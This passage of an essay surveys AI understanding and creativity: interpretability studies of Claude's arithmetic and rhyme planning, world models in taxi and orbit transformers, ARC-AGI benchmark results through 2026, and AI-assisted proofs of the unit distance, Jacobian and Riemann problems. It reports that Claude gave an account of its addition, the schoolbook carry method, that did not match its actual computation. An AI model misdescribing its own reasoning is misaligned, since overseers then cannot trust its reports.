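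Claude adds 36 and 59 along parallel paths. One estimates the size of the result and arrives at "near 92". Another looks up the last digit, since a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they give 95. The feature used to look up the last digit is also active in texts that don't look like sums. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, for instance, Claude can predict the year by adding 36 to 1959. When the researchers replaced the feature with one for two numbers ending in 9, the predicted year changed from 1995 to 1998. So the feature is a reusable part of a calculation rather than a stored answer to one sum.

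When asked how it had got 95, Claude described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens, but the trace contained no such steps. Lindsey and colleagues explain that the model learned to describe addition from people's descriptions, and learned to add separately. In this case, the model imitated people's explanation but not their method. That is another reason to be wary of a model's written reasoning, including the notes that models make in puzzle games. People can also give wrong explanations for what they do. In a 1977 report by the psychologists Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson, shoppers tended to choose the right-most of four identical pairs of stockings, and said they chose it for its quality.

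Claude writes one word at a time, but it can plan a rhyme before it starts a line. It completed a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" with a line ending in "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active at the line break, before it had written any of the second line. When researchers suppressed "rabbit", Claude wrote towards "habit" instead. In a sample of 25 other poems, they inserted "rabbit" or "green" at the line break, and Claude ended the line with the inserted word 70% of the time.

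These examples are selected successes. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight from the method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they found planned words in about half of the poems. The readable network also reproduces Claude's calculation imperfectly. The experiments are good evidence that Claude sometimes plans and reasons in steps, but they can't show how often.

### Arithmetic by many partial rules

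*Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues, 2024) found that four other language models, including two sizes of Llama 3, did arithmetic in a less impressive way, by combining many rough clues. The researchers looked at individual *neurons*, the smallest units whose activity they could measure, while a model solved problems such as 226 − 68. One neuron became active whenever the answer to a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and slightly raised the probability of every number in that range. Others responded to patterns such as an even first number. No single neuron picked out the correct answer, 158, but the small contributions of many neurons added up to it.

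When researchers switched off all the neurons for one type of rule, accuracy on the problems it applied to fell from about 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Other rules still supported the right answer. When they switched off neurons for several of the rules that applied to a particular problem, accuracy fell much further. They concluded that the models used a "bag of heuristics" rather than a robust algorithm or memorisation.

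About 3,200 neurons did most of the computation, while there are about 500,000 subtractions of whole numbers up to 1,000 that don't give a negative result. The method is therefore not a table of stored answers. It also differs from the subtraction children learn, because nothing in it guarantees a correct answer. The smaller Llama model made mistakes, mostly because the relevant neurons supported the right answer too weakly.

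Claude's addition looks like a neater version of the same thing, with one rule for the range and another for the last digit. Believers can therefore describe a mechanism as parallel paths while sceptics describe a very similar one as a bag of tricks. The rules work on sums the model hasn't seen, but probably not on much longer numbers. Nikankin and colleagues note as a limitation that these models read a number such as 226 as a single token, so they can't easily work column by column. The models also had to answer at once, whereas a reasoning model that writes out the columns may follow a more general procedure.

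### A street map of Manhattan

It can be easy to predict a legal next step without any information about the situation. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect Four that has 7 columns and 1,000 rows, in which players may drop a disc into any column that isn't full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random makes legal moves in more than 99% of positions.

Researchers trained transformers on turn-by-turn directions for taxi rides between real pick-up and drop-off points in Manhattan. Some models learned from shortest routes, some from slightly varied shortest routes, and some from random wandering. Nearly all the turns the models predicted were legal, and the model trained on shortest routes found the shortest route 97% of the time. But when the researchers reconstructed the map implied by the random-wandering model's routes, it contained streets running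 in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist. The shortest-route model's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 6% when the researchers forced detours by replacing a tenth of its turns with the legal turn it gave the lowest probability.

Vafa and colleagues tested whether a model had the right map and only made occasional mistakes. They added random mistakes to correct routes at the model's own error rate, and the map reconstructed from these routes was far closer to the real one than the map reconstructed from the model's routes. They concluded that the models were very far from having recovered the street map.

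In *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the activations inside the same models. For each intersection, they edited the activations to move the taxi there and checked whether the next turn was right for the new position. They also tested whether the activations encoded which intersection comes next along each street, and repeated the detour test in a severe form, overriding about three quarters of the turns. The table compares their results with those of the original probe for the taxi's position.

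| Training routes | Probe reads the position | Intersections where the edit usually works | Streets that a probe recovers | Rides that succeed despite detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 91% | 15% | 24% | 0% |
| Varied shortest | 92% | 17% | 12% | 0.2% |
| Random wandering | 99% | 94% | 89% | 63% |

The original probe could read the position from all three models, but only the model trained on random wandering made much use of it. That model had a good map but sometimes lost track of its position. It represents more than 4,500 intersections in a few hundred dimensions, so their patterns overlap, which researchers call *superposition*. Training included few long rides that were still far from their destination, and on such rides the signal for the true position weakens. The model can then act on the pattern for another intersection and make a turn that would be legal there. Such mistakes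 aren't random, so the comparison with random errors could not have ruled them out.

When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct position signal after every move, the share of rides without an illegal turn rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Success with detours rose only from 63% to 72%, so the model had other difficulties besides losing its place. Vafa and colleagues were right that the model was unreliable, although they were wrong about its map. Their conclusion about the two models trained on shortest routes still looks correct.

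The largest taxi model has 1.5 billion weights and only navigates, so the finding may not carry over to commercial language models, although Vafa and colleagues did find similar inconsistency in those. GPT-4 solved all of their puzzles about seating three people. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. Given the taxi result, this inconsistency could mean either that GPT-4 did not represent the seating coherently or that it did but used that representation unreliably.

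### Orbits without gravity

Johannes Kepler described the planets' orbits as ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses by a force that weakens with the square of the distance from the sun. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer trained to predict orbits would also learn something like Newton's law. After training on simulated orbits, it accurately predicted planets' positions even in solar systems it had not seen. The researchers then trained it a little further on examples of the force acting on a planet. If it had already learned something like Newton's law, a few examples should have been enough for it to predict the other forces correctly. Its force predictions were wrong, and the formula that best fitted them was nonsensical and changed from one sample of solar systems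 to another.

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) traced the failure partly to how the model received its data. The original researchers had cut each coordinate into 7,000 intervals and given each interval an unrelated symbol, so the model had to learn from scratch which positions were close together. It learned this only roughly, and calculating gravity requires knowing distances. Liu and colleagues supplied the coordinates as ordinary numbers and added noise during training so that small errors would not build up. The new model predicted orbits by fitting an ellipse to all the earlier positions, as Kepler had done. When they limited it to the most recent positions, it represented the forces instead. Newton's method needs only two recent positions, which give the planet's velocity and its distance from the sun.

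A transformer can arrive at Newton's forces, but this one did so after people who knew the answer had removed the easier method. Accurate prediction alone did not lead it to the deeper explanation. Kepler also predicted orbits accurately without discovering those forces, so the transformer's failure is weak evidence that a model has learned only surface patterns in its data.

### Three levels of understanding

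In *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Beckmann and Queloz take understanding to mean grasping how a thing's parts are connected, and they distinguish three levels. *Conceptual understanding* means having one internal feature that links the many appearances of a thing. Their example is a feature in Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in photographs. Its strongest responses are only to that bridge. *State-of-the-world understanding* connects such concepts into facts and tracks changes, much as Othello-GPT tracks its board. *Principled understanding* replaces many separate facts with one compact procedure, as when the small network switched from memorised sums to using the circle.

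For large models, the evidence is weaker at the higher levels of understanding. Features like the one for the bridge are common in these models, and the swap of Texas for California suggests that they also connect concepts into facts. But the clearest example of principled understanding comes from a tiny network that only does addition, while the arithmetic of larger models looks more like a collection of partial rules. Beckmann and Queloz accept that the higher levels exist alongside cruder mechanisms in the same model, which makes their scheme more useful than a single verdict on whether AI understands. A model may therefore answer one question from a principle and the next from a rule of thumb, and the user can't see the difference.

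They consider the objection that a feature may vary with the bridge without representing it, since any system that predicts text well must contain something that varies with the text's subject. They answer that a feature represents a thing if the model uses it to succeed at tasks involving that thing. As evidence, they cite an experiment in which researchers set the bridge feature to ten times its normal maximum and Claude described itself as the bridge. This shows that the feature can affect the output, but at a level that never occurs in normal use. The Othello edits are better evidence, because they changed one disc and the model produced moves that the new board allowed.

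A representation must also be capable of being wrong. Beckmann and Queloz suggest that training makes this possible, because it preserves a feature for the function it performs. If that function is to detect the Golden Gate Bridge, the feature is wrong when it responds to another bridge.

John Searle, who devised the Chinese room thought experiment, could accept all these experiments and still deny that the models grasp any meaning, because an internal board is only more symbols. Othello-GPT illustrates his point. If people played the same game with lamps that switch between red and green instead of discs, the records of their moves would be identical, and so would the network trained on them. Nothing inside the network determines whether its board represents discs or lamps.

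Ned Block objected that his lookup machine produced its replies by the wrong kind of process. The findings bear on this objection because adding angles on a circle, keeping track of a board and choosing a rhyme in advance are nothing like searching a list of stored conversations. Critics who care about the process can now judge the ones researchers have found.

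## Can current systems master tasks unlike any they were trained on?

In 2019 François Chollet, then an engineer at Google, argued in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that a high score on a particular task is poor evidence of intelligence, because developers can raise a system's skill to almost any level by building in more knowledge or supplying more training examples. He proposed defining intelligence as how efficiently a system learns new skills. By this definition MYCIN had almost no intelligence, however well it prescribed antibiotics, because it could not learn anything new.

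### Chollet's measure

In simplified form, Chollet's measure is an average over many tasks of this fraction:

difficulty of generalisation / (prior knowledge + experience)

Generalisation difficulty is the share of a task's solution that the training examples don't reveal. Prior knowledge is the share the system has before it starts, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning. A system's score is the difficulty divided by the sum of its prior knowledge and experience. Suppose two systems reach the same skill at a task whose difficulty is 0.6, so they would get the same mark on an ordinary exam. One starts with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.2, so it scores 0.6 / 0.3 = 2. The other starts with 0.7 and needs 0.5, so it scores 0.6 / 1.2 = 0.5.

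Nobody can calculate Chollet's measure exactly, because he defined amounts of information by the length of the shortest program that produces a solution, and no general procedure can find that program. He therefore made the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, now known as ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles that limit how much anyone can rely on prior knowledge and experience.

Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The rules depend only on simple geometry and what psychologists call *core knowledge*, such as the idea that objects hold together. The table describes an invented puzzle in which every grid starts with two shapes and one of them disappears.

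| Grid | Shape on the left | Shape on the right | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | Blue, 6 cells | Red, 3 cells | The blue shape |
| Example 2 | Red, 5 cells | Blue, 2 cells | The red shape |
| Example 3 | Green, 2 cells | Blue, 4 cells | The blue shape |
| Test | Blue, 3 cells | Yellow, 7 cells | ? |

After the first example, the rule could be to keep the blue shape, the left one or the larger one. The second example rules out blue, and the third rules out left. That leaves the larger one, so the answer is the yellow shape, although no example contained yellow. Every puzzle has its own rule, so a solver can't succeed by remembering an earlier puzzle's rule.

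### Two generations of grids

Language models grew much larger between 2020 and 2024 but improved little on these puzzles. Chollet, whom Willison (2024) quotes, wrote that GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The winner of a 2020 contest had scored about 20% with a program that tried combinations of hand-written operations until one reproduced the examples. In 2024, contestants reached 53.5% with *test-time training*, which adjusts a model's weights on a puzzle's examples before it answers. That December, OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 75.7%, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computation. OpenAI had trained o3 on the public practice puzzles, but Chollet still saw an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked.

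ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025 with the same format, but its puzzles combine several rules. In a harder version of the invented puzzle, for example, the remaining shape might also change colour if it had a hole in it. People take about 300 seconds on average to solve an ARC-AGI-2 puzzle, compared with 30 for the older puzzles. Chollet and colleagues reported that the best entry in that year's competition scored 24%, at a cost of $0.20 a puzzle. By November 2026, according to ARC Prize's *Results*, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 had reached 95.8%.

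These scores are weaker evidence of learning ability than they seem. ARC puzzles reach a model as grids of numbers that stand for colours, such as 3 for green and 6 for magenta. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) reports that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think used the right colours in its reasoning even though the prompt mentioned neither ARC nor this code, so the model had almost certainly met such puzzles in training. The Foundation, which Chollet founded with Mike Knoop, believes that leading models have practised, by design or by accident, on a great many similar puzzles. Software can generate millions of them and check the answers. A high score after that much practice shows skill, but it doesn't show how little practice a system needs, which is what Chollet had wanted to measure.

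Plain search can also solve some of the puzzles. Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching* describes a system with no neural network that looks for the short program that best compresses a puzzle's examples. It solved 13.33% of the public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaces the puzzles with simple video games. A player sees a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells and can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody tells the player what the keys do or how to win. Pressing a key might make a block slide until it hits a wall, and the player has to find out whether that helps. The first level is easy enough to serve as a lesson, and later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The designers left out letters, digits and conventions such as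 green for "go".

They also checked that the games differ from one another. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half as long as two separate programs combined. Of the games they kept, 25 are public and 110 are private. The private games are harder and mostly work by different rules.

Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers kept a game only if at least two of them finished every level. Their statement that humans can solve 100% of the games therefore means that some people solved each one. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games.

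The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent finding out the rules. The human baseline for a level is the median number of actions among the people who completed it. Each level then counts as follows:

level score = (human baseline / model's actions)²

Suppose a game has six levels, each with a human baseline of 20 actions, and a model completes the first three in 20, 25 and 40 actions before getting stuck. Its level scores are 1, 0.64 and 0.25, followed by three zeros. The scorers multiply each level's score by its number, so later levels count for more. The total is 1 × 1 + 2 × 0.64 + 3 × 0.25 = 3.03 out of a possible 1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5 + 6 = 21, or about 14%, even though the model finished half the levels. The rule also limits the credit for beating the human baseline, so one lucky level can't make up for several bad ones.

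### From under 1% to 100%

In the spring of 2026, the leading models could hardly play the games in ARC-AGI-3. The best score at release was 0.50%, from Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* later reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. Scores then rose quickly. In September, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, a harness that uses OpenAI's own memory features. The table gives scores on private games.

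| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |

With the adapter, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their advantage on this measure because it thought even a successful machine would need to explore far more. The comparison is a little unfair to the people, who earned $5 for each game they solved and nothing for saving moves. Models also have no time limit for planning between actions. But OpenAI points out that the models aren't told how their play is scored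 either, and an imitator that reached the goal by trial and error could not have used fewer actions than people.

ARC Prize announced the results of its annual competition on 4 December. Entries run offline on limited hardware, so contestants can't use the largest commercial models. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that four teams passed 85% on ARC-AGI-2, led by Yi-Chia Chen with 91.25%. Chen won the first Grand Prize, according to EconoTimes' *Chen's ARC-AGI System Records 91.25% in Offline Puzzle Test* (2026). Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 contest with 72.56%, but nobody claimed that contest's $700,000 Grand Prize.

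### Did the memory software do the work?

Astra's weights were the same in both September tests, so the 37-point difference must come mainly from what the software let the model remember. OpenAI had described the problem in July, after GPT-5.6 Sol did surprisingly badly. The standard harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every action but kept its past moves and brief notes. Once the record exceeded 175,000 characters, the harness deleted the oldest part too. One picture of the board has 4,096 cells, so the record could hold at most about 42 pictures. The adapter keeps the reasoning and replaces the record with a summary when it grows too long, a step called *compaction*.

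Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, attributes the score to the software. The most striking evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% in the adapter with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored at maximum effort in the standard harness. ARC Prize keeps the harder conditions because the standard harness provides all the information needed to solve each game and lets the model choose what to write down, which ARC Prize believes should be enough for a future AGI.

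However, the adapter contains no information about the games, so the model must have worked out what the keys did and what counted as winning. When OpenAI gave GPT-5.6 Sol the same two memory features, its score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. Astra reached 99.9% on private games, which are harder, so memory alone can't explain its success. Scores also improved without the adapter, with the best score under the standard harness rising from 0.5% in March to 81.2% in November.

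Models can also score higher with software that people design for particular games. A team at Duke University built a harness after studying three of the public games. With it, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of another game but stayed at 0% on a different one. In that case, some of the intelligence probably came from the designers, whose strategies happened to suit one game and not the other. *Schema* (2026) tested a more elaborate harness on the public games, reached 72.9%, and concluded that leading models have the ability to understand unfamiliar environments.

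The standard harness seems to have hidden an ability that the model already had. A person would also play badly if they forgot every thought after each move and had only a list of moves and a few notes. Losing its earlier reasoning could also explain why, in ARC Prize's figures, Astra scored 35.2% in the standard harness with no reasoning effort but only 17.5% with low effort. With no private reasoning, the model may have put more of its thinking into its replies, which the harness kept.

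But Constantin is right about the comparison that spread most widely at Astra's launch, which set Astra's 99.9% against GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% even though the scores came from different harnesses. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7% to Sol's 7.8%, still a large gain in less than two months. Chollet told The Decoder, in *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, that using different settings for different companies creates "a potential parity issue", but that he could accept this if testers clearly report the settings and the cost. ARC Prize now publishes both scores.

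### Astra's notes

In the standard harness, a model has to decide what to write down for its next turn, and Astra invented a shorthand for these notes. In one game it wrote "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west", where P is the player's position and "empty" means the player was carrying nothing. In another, it numbered the colours and planned a sequence of moves with phrases such as "retract10 to2", meaning to shorten the mechanism of colour 10 to length 2. ARC Prize called these notes a compact symbolic model of the game and found them more precise and dense than other models' notes.

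Astra went further when it had a place to run its own code. It wrote a program to find routes through a maze with guards, then added one for combat and one for moving patrols. Another program compared its predictions with what happened on the screen. Winograd had to write SHRDLU's model of the blocks by hand, but Astra worked out a new model for each game. Minsky thought programs would have to do this before they could stop starting from scratch.

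Gary Marcus had campaigned for symbolic world models for nearly a decade, often in the face of hostility. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he called it extraordinarily vindicating that an OpenAI product now builds and uses them. He thought the key question was how robust this ability is, and complained that outsiders know little about how the system works.

The notes support his view that such models are useful. They give weaker support for building symbolic machinery into a system by hand, because a network trained on text and rewards may have learned the habit from code and algebra in its training data. OpenAI would have to say more about Astra's design to settle that.

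It is also possible that the notes don't guide Astra's moves, much as Claude's schoolbook account of its addition didn't describe how it added. That is less likely here, because the standard harness discards Astra's private reasoning, so the notes are one of the few things carried from one turn to the next. A tester could check by secretly changing a note, for example by shifting the player's recorded position two cells to the left, and seeing whether Astra's next moves fit the false position. Researchers ran a similar test on Othello-GPT by altering its internal board.

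### Cost, practice and closed worlds

Astra's 99.9% score cost $18,817, or about $342 for each of the 55 games in the set. That is about 27 times the $12.78 that ARC Prize paid its human testers for each game they attempted, before bonuses. The energy a tester's brain used on a game would cost less than a tenth of a cent as electricity. But Chollet's fraction has no term for money or energy, so the price is relevant to how useful the ability is, not to whether the machine has it. The price could also fall. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes a system built on an open model that scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard, using a single graphics card for nine hours.

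A more serious objection is that a model may have practiced on similar games before the test. The score counts only what the model does inside a game, not its training. If a company had trained a model on a million invented games of the same kind, that model might need few actions in a new one, just as an experienced chess player needs little time to find a good move. In Chollet's fraction, that training would add to the prior knowledge in the denominator and lower the result. ARC Prize warned of such training when it released the games, and outsiders can't inspect Astra's training data to check for it.

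The earlier grid puzzles show how narrow practised skill can be. Thinking Machines' Inkling 2 Small scored 81.7% on the ARC-AGI-2 grids and Claude Sonnet 5.5 scored 83.9%, but on the games they scored 2.55% and 72.44%. Different harnesses may explain part of that gap. But a model can evidently become good at the grids without being able to play the games, and it could likewise become good at the games without being able to do whatever comes after them.

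The private games follow rules that the public ones don't contain, so a model that had only memorised the public games would fail. Skill at exploring unfamiliar games would also be broader than any skill the programs of the 1970s had. Frieder's agents test guesses about the rules with short bursts of action, then save the confirmed rules and the rejected guesses in files. Nobody trained the system's weights on the test games, although one version used weights adjusted by further reward training. Many people also come to the games with years of video game practice, but a developer can choose a model's practice with this particular test in mind. A better comparison would need a model whose training data contained no games of this kind, and no developer has published such a comparison for a system as strong as Astra.

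ARC Prize accepts the remaining objection, that the games are small, closed worlds. Each follows fixed rules, so a player who presses a key once and sees a block move has learned what that key does in that situation. If the key worked only seven times in ten, the player would need many more trials to learn its effect. Nothing in the games changes while a player thinks, and a new level appears as soon as the player succeeds. A new manager in a failing shop may not find out for a year whether cutting prices was a mistake. Marcus expected Astra to have many problems with open-ended real-world tasks and to do best where its answers could be checked.

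### Why ARC Prize does not call it AGI

The games' designers had said in advance that to beat the games, a system had to match human efficiency on first seeing them, averaged over all the private games. With the adapter, Astra met that standard on the games it played. OpenAI used the score to support its announcement of an AGI era, but ARC Prize had said at the release that a perfect score would not prove AGI, and it maintained that position in September.

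ARC Prize's reason is its definition of AGI, which is a system that can acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test exploring, working out how a situation behaves, finding a goal and planning, all within a tightly limited format. Astra's result is strong evidence that a current system can learn new tasks of this kind at least as quickly as people do. The definition also covers skills such as calming a frightened child or running a business, which no set of short games could test.

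This is a fair reason, and it would be hard to accuse ARC Prize of inventing it after the event. But the *ARC-AGI-3* paper was less cautious in April, when it said that machines capable of "highly efficient adaptation" to produce major innovations were well out of reach. Within five months, a model was adapting to unfamiliar games more efficiently than most people, so the part about adaptation is out of date, though the part about innovation is still disputed.

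ARC-AGI-4, which Faisal says the foundation plans to launch in the first quarter of 2027, is meant to test what the organisers call the "invention gap", the difference between applying known ideas well and producing new ones. In its earlier tests, ARC Prize kept only tasks that ordinary people could do. But few people ever have an important idea that nobody has had before, so the designers will have to accept small inventions as success or compare machines with unusually inventive people.

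## Can a system that only imitates make a discovery?

In 1843 Ada Lovelace published notes on the Analytical Engine, a mechanical computer that Charles Babbage had designed but never built. She wrote that it had no pretensions to originate anything and could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". People have used her remark ever since to argue that a machine can't create anything new.

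In his 1950 paper on the imitation game, Turing answered Lovelace's claim that a machine can do only what people know how to order it to do. He doubted that people could be sure their own ideas were original, since those ideas might have grown from what a teacher taught them. Machines also often surprised him, because nobody sees at once everything that follows from a set of instructions. He expected learning machines whose teachers would know little about what went on inside them. Lovelace's description fits MYCIN, whose rules people wrote one by one, much better than it fits a language model.

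David Deutsch, a physicist at Oxford, argued in his 2012 essay *Creative Blocks* that the laws of physics make AGI possible, but that six decades of research had brought it no closer. He saw creativity, the ability to produce new explanations, as the core of intelligence, and he thought no program had any. As an example of a program that would have it, he imagined one that explained dark matter well enough for a physics journal to publish the result.

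Mathematics is a convenient place to look for machine creativity because people can check whether a proof is correct and, usually, whether it is new.

### Erdős's unit distances

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. In a square grid, each point away from the edges has four neighbours at distance 1, so n points give about 2n pairs. Each point also has twelve others at distance 5, four along the rows and columns and eight that are 3 steps one way and 4 the other. If the whole grid shrinks to a fifth of its size, those distances become 1, and n points give about 6n pairs. By using larger distances that occur even more often, Erdős reached n^(1 + C/log log n) pairs, where C is a constant. The term C/log log n shrinks towards zero as n grows, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do essentially better.

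In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model proved him wrong. For infinitely many values of n, it constructed arrangements of n points with at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed number above zero. Will Sawin, a mathematician at Princeton, then showed that δ can be 0.014. At that rate, a millionfold increase in the number of points multiplies the pairs by about 1.21 million.

Erdős's grid points correspond to numbers of the form a + bi, where a and b are whole numbers and i is the square root of −1. The model instead used richer number systems, in which each number has f positions in the plane. It looked for special numbers at distance 1 from the origin in all f positions. Adding a special number to any other number moves that number by exactly 1 in every position, so if we plot only one position of each number, the points before and after the addition are one unit apart. As f grows, there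 are more points and more special numbers. Suppose there were 1000^f points and each was one unit from 2^f others. There would be about half of 2000^f pairs, which is the number of points raised to a power that approaches log 2000 / log 1000, or about 1.10, as f grows.

Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof, simplified it and added comments in Alon, Bloom and colleagues' *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*. Sawin explained there that people had missed the idea because every choice of number system gives Erdős's bound if f stays fixed, so there was no sign that a different system would help. Jacob Tsimerman, a mathematician at the University of Toronto, had briefly tried to build a counterexample with f bounded. He had thought of letting f grow, but found it "a very scary dynamic" that often doesn't work out.

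People did very little to find this proof. According to OpenAI (2026), the model was general-purpose, not trained specifically for mathematics, and the company gave it the problem as part of a collection of Erdős's questions. The model produced the mathematics in one attempt, and people then used OpenAI's coding assistant to improve the writing.

### A counterexample that readers can check

The Jacobian conjecture, from 1939, concerns maps that turn one list of numbers into another using only addition and multiplication. The *Jacobian determinant* of a map measures, roughly, how much the map stretches space near each point. If the determinant is the same everywhere and isn't zero, the map never sends two neighbouring points to the same place. The conjecture was that such a map never sends any two points to the same place, so another map of the same kind can undo it.

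On 20 July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a counterexample that he had found with the model Claude Fable 5. With u = 1 + xy, it turns the numbers x, y and z into these three:

u³z + y²u(4 + 3xy)

y + 3xu²z + 3xy²(4 + 3xy)

2x − 3x²y − x³z

The determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends both (0, 0, −1/4) and (1, −3/2, 13/2) to (−1/4, 0, 0). At the second point, u is −1/2, so the first formula gives −13/16 + 9/16 = −1/4, and the other two give zero. The map therefore has no inverse, so the conjecture is false in three dimensions. It is also false in higher dimensions as a result, though the two-dimensional case was still open in July. Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026), in *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, confirmed the result in the proof-checking system Isabelle. They note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with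 prompting the question and Claude with work that led to the map.

The mathematician Terence Tao worked out why the map behaves this way in *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), building on a geometric explanation that had appeared after the announcement. A cubic polynomial such as (t − 1)(t − 2)(t − 3) can be split into a linear factor and a quadratic one. The linear factor could be any of the three, so three different pairs have the same product. But if a pair changes only slightly, the root of its linear factor hardly moves, so one can still tell which root it is. Multiplication can therefore give distant pairs the same product, but never neighbouring ones. Tao was surprised that a suitable collection of these pairs is equivalent to ordinary three-dimensional space, and he had no fully satisfying geometric reason for it.

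### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers thin out in a fairly regular way. A standard formula predicts about 78,627 of them below a million, and the actual count is 78,498. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann connected the errors in such predictions to the inputs at which the zeta function equals zero, called its zeros. He conjectured that all of these zeros, apart from a simple known family, lie on one line. If they do, the error in the count below a million can't exceed about 550, and similar limits hold for every larger number.

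In August 2026, according to Anthropic, a research version of Claude raised the proportion of zeros proven to lie on the critical line from 41.6% to 67.2%. By October, an AI proof had shown that no zero lies more than 3/8 from the line. Mathematicians had previously excluded only distances of 1/2 or more. Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through that proof. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof of the full Riemann hypothesis that he had made with Claude.

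Alpöge contributed far more here than anyone had to the unit distance proof. He had prepared for the problem since his student days, saw how to combine two ideas in a simplified setting, and steered Claude towards the corresponding setting for the real problem. The argument derives from a method that Sergei Stepanov used for an easier relative of the hypothesis. That method depends on counting how many times over a function vanishes at a point, and there is nothing obvious to count in that way for whole numbers. Alpöge and Claude found a substitute in a chain of transformations called theta lifts, and Claude proposed using about √X of them for primes up to X, or about a thousand for primes up to a million. According to Alpöge, Claude outpaced him near the end, in areas of mathematics that he hadn't mastered.

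He published the proof as 17 million lines of Lean, a language whose kernel, a small program, checks that every step follows from earlier ones. A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it. Volunteers had confirmed that the code compiled, that it proved the standard statement of the hypothesis and not an easier one, and that several independent checkers accepted it. They ran the checkers on an exported copy so that malicious code in the original could not interfere.

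Nobody could read the proof in that form, but it shrank quickly. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, records that Luke Sernau, working with Claude and colleagues at Anthropic, cut it to about 76,000 lines by 25 November, and that the shorter version passed the same kinds of checks. Liu (2026), in *On a complete written proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, then gave a full proof in ordinary mathematical prose, relying only on published results, not on the code.

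### What copying cannot explain

If no proof of these three results existed beforehand, the systems can't have copied one from stored answers. Such claims can be mistaken. In October 2025 an OpenAI executive announced that GPT-5 had solved ten of Erdős's problems, when it had found solutions already in print. The same mistake is very unlikely here, because specialists had worked on all three problems for decades. *Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026) reports that even after Alpöge's July announcement, a Claude model answered that nobody had found a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, as its training data would have led it to do.

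A surface trick doesn't explain the result either, because a checker accepts a proof only if every step is valid. The objection that models learn patterns that fail outside their training examples is harder to dismiss. Melanie Matchett Wood, one of the nine mathematicians, pointed out that looking only at the unit distance result leaves out all the times AI has claimed a proof and been wrong. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, wrote that the best autonomous AI mathematics had come from going through whole lists of problems and solving some. A model with a 1% chance of solving each of 300 open problems would have a 95% chance of solving at least one. Such a model would be unreliable, but its successes would still require something other than copying.

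These results have no bearing on the charge that models behave correctly without grasping any meaning.

### New ideas or new combinations?

Most parts of the unit distance proof were old. Number theorists had known since the 1960s how to build the towers of number systems it needed, and had used them in other areas. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website devoted to Erdős's problems, called the construction a natural, though highly non-trivial, generalisation of Erdős's own. But the number theorist Arul Shankar concluded that current models can have "original ingenious ideas" and carry them out.

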